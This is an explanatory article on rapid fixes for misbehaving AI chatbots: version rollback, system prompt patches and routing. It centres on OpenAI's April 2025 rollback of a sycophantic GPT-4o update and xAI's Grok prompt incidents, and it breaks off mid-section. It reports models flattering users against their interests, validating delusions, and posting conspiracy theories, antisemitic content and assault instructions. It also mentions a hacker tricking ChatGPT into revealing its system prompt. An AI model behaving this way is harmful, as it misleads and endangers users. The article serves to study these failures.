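# Version Rollback, System Prompt Patches and Model Routing as Rapid Fixes for Misbehaving AI Models

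## What a provider can change in a running AI model

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which turn text into probabilities for the text that follows. Companies test a model before release but discover some faults only when millions of people use it. The model may flatter users, produce slurs, or respond carelessly to someone in distress. Correcting the weights requires further training, which is slow, so the company that runs the service (the provider) usually tries something quicker first.

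A provider can replace the current version of a model with an earlier one, which is called a rollback. It can also edit the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages and that the user rarely sees. An edit that suppresses or corrects a behavior is called a system prompt patch. The provider can also automatically send some messages to a different model from the one the user selected, which is called routing. The service stays up during all of these changes.

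### The path of one message

When a user asks a chatbot app about a medicine, the app's software first adds the earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps some stored facts about the user, and settings such as how much the model should reason before it answers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI stresses that its users interact with all of this, and with monitoring and policy enforcement, as well as with the model.

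The software also puts the system prompt at the top. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in Claude's apps opens with one, which supplies current facts about the company's products and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "system" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever built the application, and "user" messages from the person typing, and the model should prioritize them in that order when they conflict. In everyday use, "system prompt" covers both the system and developer text. Providers also edit it for routine reasons. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

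Users have often picked the model from a menu, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It bases the choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the router can itself learn to behave incorrectly.

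The weights of the chosen model produce the reply, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Checks outside the model may inspect the request or the reply and block it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists protections trained into the model separately from real-time checks and monitoring. With the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went further by monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, as an extra layer of protection in addition to the model's training.

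A provider can edit any of these layers, at different speeds and for different groups of people.

| Layer | What the provider can edit | Rough time once it has decided | Whom the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product software | Settings, memory, how much history the model receives | Hours, longer if users must install an update | Users of that app |
| System prompt | The wording of the instructions | Hours | Users of the provider's own apps, and seldom API customers |
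| Router | Which conversations go to which model | Probably hours | The plans or conversations that the rule covers |
| Weights, by swapping versions | Which trained version answers | About a day for a very large service | Everyone whose requests go to that version |
| Weights, by further training | The learned behavior itself | Weeks to months | The same people, after a new release |
| Output filters | Rules for blocking | Probably hours | Anyone whose traffic passes through the filter |

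The best evidence on how long these changes take is for prompt edits and version swaps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that when a GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users in April 2025, the company edited the prompt late on a Sunday night and then needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. The only guide to how long further training takes is the ordinary pace of releases, and OpenAI had shipped five major GPT-4o updates in about a year.

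A provider can limit a change to certain users. In December 2025, OpenAI switched off automatic routing to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting. Whether a change reaches a user can also depend on their model setting. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT, eligible users whose menu was set to "Latest" moved to it, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept that model.

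### Chatbot users and API customers

Many people use these models through another company's product. An airline or a software firm, for example, sends text to the model over an API, an interface for programs, and usually writes its own system prompt. Anthropic's prompt updates for its apps do not apply to its API, so when a patch corrects the model's behavior in the Claude app, other companies' products still run the same weights without the patch.

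OpenAI, however, reserves the right to insert system messages above the developer's text, and its Model Spec says that developers may not know the messages exist. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI's published prompts include text the company injects ahead of API requests to its Grok models.

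Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Of the eight companies the institute reviewed, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Even Anthropic publishes just one version for each current model, and it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that the public cannot read.

### What training leaves in the weights

A new model begins as a base model, which is trained to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes the base model on good responses from people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness,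 safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behavior.

If training gives somewhat too much weight to whether users like an answer, many small updates will push the model toward pleasing answers on all kinds of subjects. This can happen without anyone writing an instruction for it, and there is no line of code to delete afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with its specification, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

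A model's reply *y* is a random draw from a distribution *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *s*, *u*), where *θ* is the weights, *s* is the system prompt and *u* is the conversation so far.

- A system prompt patch replaces *s* with a new text *s′* and keeps *θ*.
- A rollback of the model replaces *θ* with earlier weights, for every prompt and every conversation.
- Routing replaces *θ* with another model's weights, but only for those *u* that meet some condition, such as signs of acute distress.

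A system prompt patch leaves the learned tendency in *θ*, so the added sentence has to outweigh it in each conversation. It may well succeed, since post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. But if the provider removes the sentence, or the same weights receive a request without it, the model returns to its old output distribution.

### Between doing nothing and switching off

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to respond to a problem with a deployed model. A provider can block individual users, limit how often people may call the model, restrict its features (for example, by filtering outputs) or its permitted uses, or, at the extreme, withdraw or even destroy the model. The paper's table has no entry for editing a system prompt or passing a conversation to another model, perhaps because the paper focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model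 that helps someone design a pathogen. It discusses rollback under full withdrawal, with the caution that a provider may have to withdraw earlier versions as well if it cannot tell whether going back would solve the problem.

Microsoft fully withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been up long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Once businesses depend on a model, shutting it down breaks their applications and may send them to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that this will make companies less willing to pull a model. Milder fixes are appealing in large part for this reason. All of these fixes, including shutdown, work only if the provider controls access to the model, since it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

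Software engineers have long argued over a similar choice between rolling back and "rolling forward", which means keeping the faulty release and adding a small correction. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) gives Google's view that engineers should roll back first and investigate second. People make mistakes when they write corrections under pressure, and even a correction that works moves the system further from a tested state and may uncover other bugs. Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, according to the company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Its engineers believed they had found the cause of an older fault, so they rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an earlier workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then degraded answers from at least one model.

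A system prompt patch is a form of rolling forward, so Hilton's warning should apply to it. But in Hilton's setting, restoring the old version is faster than writing new code. With a language model, the patch is faster because it may be a single sentence, while the old version is an enormous file that has to run on a whole fleet of machines. A provider that needs a quick fix therefore has a good reason to patch first and roll back second.

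### Staged rollout and the version to go back to

Providers also limit the damage from a faulty change by releasing it to a few users first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its engineering handbook, defines a canary as a partial and time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before they proceed. If a faulty release gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, the overall failure rate is 1%. Before a launch, OpenAI runs small A/B tests in which some users get the new model and the rest keep the old one. Anthropic deploys to small canary groups.

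The same arithmetic applies to bad behavior, but the evaluation is harder. Unlike a failed web request, a flattering answer produces no error code that a machine can count, and the user may give it a thumbs-up.

If a bad version is released anyway, a rollback requires an earlier version to return to. Google's chapter describes a deployment without one, in which the engineers have to find the defect, fix it and ship the fix while users keep seeing errors. A provider that has stored an old AI model's weights must still find machines for the model and get it running on current software before it can be used again. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, but it also reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. *An update on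 our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the same burden in discussing that model, which Anthropic retired in January 2026.

A rollback is therefore easiest while the provider still serves the old version alongside the new one. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the ChatGPT default in May 2026. During those months, returning to GPT-5.3 would have mostly meant redirecting traffic and adding capacity.

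Even then, the old version may no longer work with the systems around it. Hilton gives the example of a database that engineers have altered for the new release, leaving the old program with a format it wasn't built to handle. He recommends shipping an intermediate version that can handle both formats, and practicing rollbacks every few weeks even when nothing is wrong. Language models have a similar problem. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers faults in its programming assistant in spring 2026, Anthropic says it tunes the product's software and prompts to each new model for weeks before release. Restoring the old model while keeping the new prompts may therefore create a combination that nobody has tested.

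### Where the time goes

The time to a fix has three parts: detecting the problem, deciding on a remedy, and propagating the remedy to everyone affected. The rough times in the table above cover only propagation, which is often the shortest part.

Automated monitoring can detect faults quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. A less noticeable fault in GPT-5.2 lasted 25 days. On January 10, 2026, while shortening some of the model's reasoning-time settings, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which it restored on February 4. It had adjusted a neighboring setting only the day before, so the edit itself was evidently quick, and most of the 25 days presumably passed before anyone noticed the fault.

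In one of the Claude Code cases, the fix required changing only one default value, but deciding to change it took much of the time. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that the program had become less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible with startup notices and a selector, but most people stayed on the default. On April 7, after 34 days, Anthropic set the default back to high.

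A bug at Anthropic in August 2025 shows that both finding a fault and rolling out its fix can be slow. From August 5, the bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, the company's evaluations missed the problem, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The share rose after an unrelated load-balancing change on August 29, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the bug appeared. The fix reached the company's own platforms and Google's cloud service by September 16, but the rollout on Amazon's was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

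## The April 2025 rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, severely sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users against the evidence or their interests. OpenAI noticed the problem, chose a remedy and delivered it to users in about five days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) collected examples that users had posted. In one, ChatGPT described a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, as genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. In another, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

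OpenAI patched GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its sycophancy and began rolling back the update within a day, so the case allows some comparison of the two fixes.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published a short post on April 29 and a fuller report on May 2. The report gives the sequence of events by day, but seldom by hour.

| Event | Date in 2025 | Days since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
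| Rollout begins | Thursday, April 24 | 0 |
| Rollout complete | Friday, April 25 | 1 |
| OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving | Sunday, April 27 | 3 |
| System prompt patch | Late on Sunday, April 27 | 3 |
| Rollback begins | Monday, April 28 | 4 |
| Rollback complete | Tuesday, April 29 | 5 |

OpenAI spent about three of the five days detecting the problem and deciding to roll back the update. It spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had started the rollback "last night", had finished it for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces his post.

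Detection took up only part of the first three days. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the full rollout monitoring early usage and feedback. But The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday Altman had already publicly conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix. He may have meant an older habit of the model, since the article says he admitted that it "still" did this. Some of OpenAI's own testers also had doubts before the launch. A faster response would therefore have depended more on giving weight to what people had already noticed than on better monitoring.

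### What went wrong in training

Each GPT-4o update combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company's main example is a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

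A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose training scores each answer as

*R* = (1 − *w*) *P* + *w* *T*,

where *P* is the primary reward, *T* is the thumbs reward and *w* is the weight on the thumbs. Suppose also that flattery lowers *P* by 2 points and raises *T* by 3.

- With *w* at 0.30, flattery changes the total by −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5, so training discourages it.
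- If one team raises *w* to 0.35, the change is −0.25, and training still discourages flattery.
- If another team leaves *w* alone but improves the model's memory, the model may get better at guessing what a user wants to hear. Say flattery now raises *T* by 4. The change is −0.2.
- With both adjustments, the change is −1.3 + 1.4 = +0.1, and training starts to reward flattery.

Neither team would have seen the sign flip in its own test. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It says only that the memory feature makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

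Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guesses more specifically that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up. Such predictors normally learn from comparisons between two answers, but this one would have had to learn from ratings of single answers, and Lambert thinks it was too easy to exploit. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one.

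*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives some independent support for OpenAI's diagnosis. It reports that the company decided on Sunday to revert the update, before it had diagnosed the cause. The next day, teams reviewed the components of the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

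### Why the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI tested the model with fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and with safety evaluations. It also had experienced staff chat with the model, which it calls a "vibe check", and ran a small A/B test. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the checks OpenAI required for deployment measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

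The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a good score on that measure showed mainly that the training had worked. Users may also have taken time to tire of the flattery, and until they did, the data would have shown them as satisfied. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes enjoying the praise for her outlines until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

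Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had produced many candidate versions and put a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

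OpenAI concedes in its report that it had to choose between good metrics and the testers' subjective doubts, and that it was wrong to follow the metrics. Lambert is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and that nearly all of them looked good, and he says researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a hunch. That explains the mistake, but no metric measured what the testers were worried about, so the good results could not show that their doubts were unfounded.

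### The prompt before and after

On Monday, April 28, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a different explanation. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the post in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). He asked whether anyone had captured the system prompts from before and after the fix. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had tricked the model into revealing both. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), a file in Pliny's public collection, has the fullest text of the paragraph that changed.

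| Subject | Old wording | New wording, saved April 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Adapt to the user; "Try to match the users vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" |
| Praise | No instruction | "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Manner | Feel natural and show "genuine curiosity" | Be direct, professional and honest in a way that reflects OpenAI's values |
| Follow-up questions | A "very simple" one, when natural | A "general" one, when natural |

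A model can make up text when asked for its prompt, but the separate extractions here agree closely, and OpenAI later commented on the "vibe" phrase without disputing that it was real. Goldman describes the new wording as the prompt in use after the rollback. However, the file's time stamp shows that Pliny saved it shortly before 3 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, and Altman said the rollback began that night. The new paragraph was therefore almost certainly the Sunday patch, used while the faulty weights were still running.

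The old wording predates the update, which suggests that it did not cause the flattery. An extracted prompt dated a month earlier, *gpt4o tasks and automation 03272025* (2025), already has the instruction to match the user's vibe. That version also told the model to continue with casual conversation if natural, so the April wording was, if anything, a little more restrained. *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025) records nearly the same sentences in the mid-April prompt for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. This is weaker evidence, because models with different weights can respond differently to the same words.

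Willison added a correction to his post after OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. In its May 2 report, OpenAI also attributed the sycophancy to training. The dates of the prompts support the company's later explanation over McLaughlin's.

McLaughlin may still have been partly right. An instruction to match the user's mood could have been fairly harmless with the March weights and much worse with weights that had just been trained to please users. In the previous section's notation, the reply depends on both *θ* and *s*, so a change in *θ* can alter the effect of the same *s*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, notes in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that OpenAI did not make clear whether the system prompt had changed along with the model. The wording had changed slightly since March, but nobody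 has shown that this mattered.

As for how well the patch worked, OpenAI says it pushed the new prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". It gives no measurement, and it replaced the weights anyway. Several people with relevant experience doubted that a prompt could do more:

- Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that fine-tuning embeds the flattery in the weights, where switching features on or off cannot remove it, as The Decoder reported.
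- Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. According to VentureBeat's summary, she considered system prompts too blunt a tool for behavior as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, and said OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.
- Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that a model told to avoid sycophancy might learn to avoid it only when it would be obvious.

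These judgments were made during a controversy, without tests to support them. OpenAI's actions are better evidence, because it had a patch in place by Monday morning and still chose to spend a day on a full rollback.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI's posts refer only to an "earlier" or "previous" version, and accounts differ over whether that was the March 2025 or November 2024 model. The evidence for March is much stronger. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on November 20, January 29 and March 27 before the one in April, so the previous version should be the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on information from inside the company, confirm that OpenAI reverted to a version released in late March, known internally as GG.

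GG, the restored version, was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. While the April update was still live, Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the plural covers GG. Al-Sibai reports in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable* that users had been complaining for weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That was probably true in comparison with HH, but OpenAI gave no hint that its chief executive had just criticized the restored version too.

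OpenAI could have rolled back further than GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI combines many changes in each new set of weights, and a rollback undoes all of them. A provider can remove one sentence from a prompt, but it cannot restore the January model's personality and keep the March model's mathematical ability without more training. Providers are therefore likely to tolerate more faults in an update that is more useful in other respects.

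The January version may also have had the problem. In March, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out at the end of that month, so some of these people may have been using an earlier version.

After the rollback, GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's release notes list no newer GPT-4o model before GPT-5 replaced it in August, so the milder fault remained for more than three months after OpenAI announced the fix. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. The newspaper does not tie each case to a version, so we cannot tell from these figures how much harm GG did or how much a deeper rollback would have prevented. The California teenager Adam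 Raine died in April after conversations about suicide that had begun in March, so the April update cannot have started that pattern.

According to the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 validated users less, but many of them complained that it was cold, and Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### What OpenAI promised

In its first post, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and revise both its training and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the second, it promised changes to the launch process itself:

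- It would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It committed to doing this on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its other tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
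- It would announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest to check, and OpenAI kept it only in part. On May 12, it announced in its release notes a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that affected only image generation. It also included the June 6 rollback of o4-mini, and the next day it listed known limitations of a voice update, including rare sounds resembling advertisements. But the notes for the updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 describe improvements in style and quality and list no known limitations.

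There is some evidence that OpenAI ran the sycophancy tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. The labels suggest that these scores come from OpenAI's own offline testing. If so, the company was measuring sycophancy by the time of GPT-5 and had reduced it considerably. Jang had also said that OpenAI was working on preset personalities because a single default that suited everyone was "not feasible", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*. By November 2025 users could choose among options such as "candid" and "friendly".

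OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most, but outsiders can hardly check it because the public normally sees nothing when a company holds back a model over its personality. The quick rollback of o4-mini in June doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep the promise, since it had already deployed that version.

Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but thought OpenAI had learned too narrow a lesson. He argued that the company would now test for sycophancy because it had caused embarrassment, but might still have no tests for other faults that the Model Spec forbids. He wanted the hands-on testers to have a veto. He also noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, even though it had named them as a likely contributor to the sycophancy.

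### OpenAI's account and its employees' accounts

OpenAI's report explains the failure in more detail than companies usually give, and its most believable parts are the admissions that made the company look bad. OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, which its own rules discouraged, and that it overrode its testers. Adler, who had criticized the company days earlier, gave it credit for plainly admitting the missing test. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirmed both admissions.

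The same interviews also show that OpenAI's account was incomplete. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees said that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. These accounts can both be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI's version makes the warning sound much vaguer than it was.

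Retention is another difference. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, without elaborating. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric by April 2025, and HH did well on it. Lambert had rejected the theory that OpenAI deliberately made the model flattering, partly because people who train model behavior at the leading companies had told him they did not think about retention at all. He may be right about intent, and about the people he spoke to. But the managers who chose among the finished candidates were looking at return rates, so pressure for engagement could affect the result even if nobody training the model considered it.

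John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that OpenAI had explained why it should have caught the problem but gave too little detail about how the training went wrong to tell a deployment slip from something much more serious. The effect of the Sunday patch is also publicly unknown. OpenAI had two sets of weights and two prompts, so it could have run the same sycophancy test on all four combinations to learn how much of the flattery each fix removed. Outsiders had little chance of doing this, since the update was available only in ChatGPT, not to developers through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The public had also lost access to the faulty weights by Tuesday night.

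## Grok's repeated system prompt reversals

The system prompt was often the cause of problems with xAI's chatbot Grok, whereas GPT-4o's flattery came from training and OpenAI's prompt edit was a stopgap. Elon Musk owns both xAI and the social network X, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. In February, May and July 2025, xAI withdrew instructions it had given Grok after users noticed problems with its answers. It also added instructions to suppress habits that came from the model itself.

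Deleting a bad instruction removes the cause of the fault, so Grok's history should show prompt fixes at their best.

### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17. Within days, users who asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty were getting Donald Trump's name. xAI responded with a system prompt patch that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it found the root cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

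That weekend, users who asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation found a different instruction. Grok's displayed reasoning mentioned an order not to name Musk or Trump. MacRumors (2025) reproduces a February 23 post that gives the wording as "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports reproducing the behavior once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. xAI did not say when the instruction was added. Grok 3 was less than a week old, and the reversal seems to have come within about a day of the first complaints.

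Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the system is working as it should", because xAI had made its prompts public and users had caught the problem. But according to The Decoder, he also said that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live. The prompt that users had extracted also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep Grok from pasting the prompt into its answers by accident.

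The reversal worked at first. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, repeated the question in early March, and Grok answered "Elon Musk" without qualification. But by April 13, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 were calling the question difficult and inconclusive, even when the tester rephrased it. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If that is right, xAI had changed something else, perhaps through further training. Restoring an old prompt can't preserve the old behavior if the company then changes the model. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other controls too.

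### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

The next faulty instruction went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball salaries and a picture of a dog. When users told Grok it was off topic, it apologized and then said more about South Africa, so they could not correct the fault within the conversation.

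Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented Grok's replies that day. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the episode lasted a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that many of the replies were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation.

xAI restored the previous prompt, which mostly ended the behavior. A report in the AI Incident Database noted that some users could apparently still set Grok off by asking it to "jork it". This may have been because Grok reads earlier posts on X, including its own.

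On May 15, Grok also said it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust because "mainstream sources" cited it. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. The Decoder also considered it a possible side effect, since the temporary instructions reportedly included general skepticism toward mainstream narratives. But the prompt that xAI published on May 16, after the reversal, still told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. By May 21, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from academic sources, probably with that wording still in place. If so, the wording alone did not produce the denial every time, although it may have made such answers more likely.

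xAI then promised three controls, which *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* lists:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, along with a log of changes.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

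xAI already had a review process in May. Whoever made the edit had got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, used GitHub logs to trace what followed. On Sunday, July 6, xAI published a rewritten prompt, an edit that The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* timed at 7:01 p.m. Eastern. The new prompt told Grok that its responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims were well substantiated. It also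 told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and mocked Jewish surnames. It also told X users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, an attorney, and assault him.

xAI took several measures within hours. It switched off the bot's replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a period that afternoon in which Grok posted only images, and then not even those. An early version of The Verge's story, *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, found the "politically incorrect" line still in the public prompt after the text replies had stopped. xAI removed it that evening. Meanwhile the company was deleting posts and had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to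 the announcement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

A shutdown stopped the posts before the prompt edit became public. Grok returned with a different prompt and apparently a new filter, so outsiders could not tell how much the prompt edit contributed to any change in its behavior.

### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11, and blamed text that had never been in the public prompt. According to its statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, engineers updated some code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific on July 7. The update unexpectedly appended a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. It was live for 16 hours, which is the time until xAI switched off the replies. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying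 language model and affected no other service.

To find the harmful wording, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one component at a time to measure its effect. Willison (2025) quotes the three passages xAI singled out. The first described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

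The instruction about tone is obviously risky on X, where Grok answers inside public threads. If earlier posts are hateful, matching their tone means writing something hateful, and Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread that the next user asks it to answer. ChatGPT's similar "vibe" instruction had not caused GPT-4o's flattery, but that instruction was used in private chats, and a provider has to test a prompt in the setting where it will run.

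xAI's account conflicts with the public record, or at least leaves a gap, in three places.

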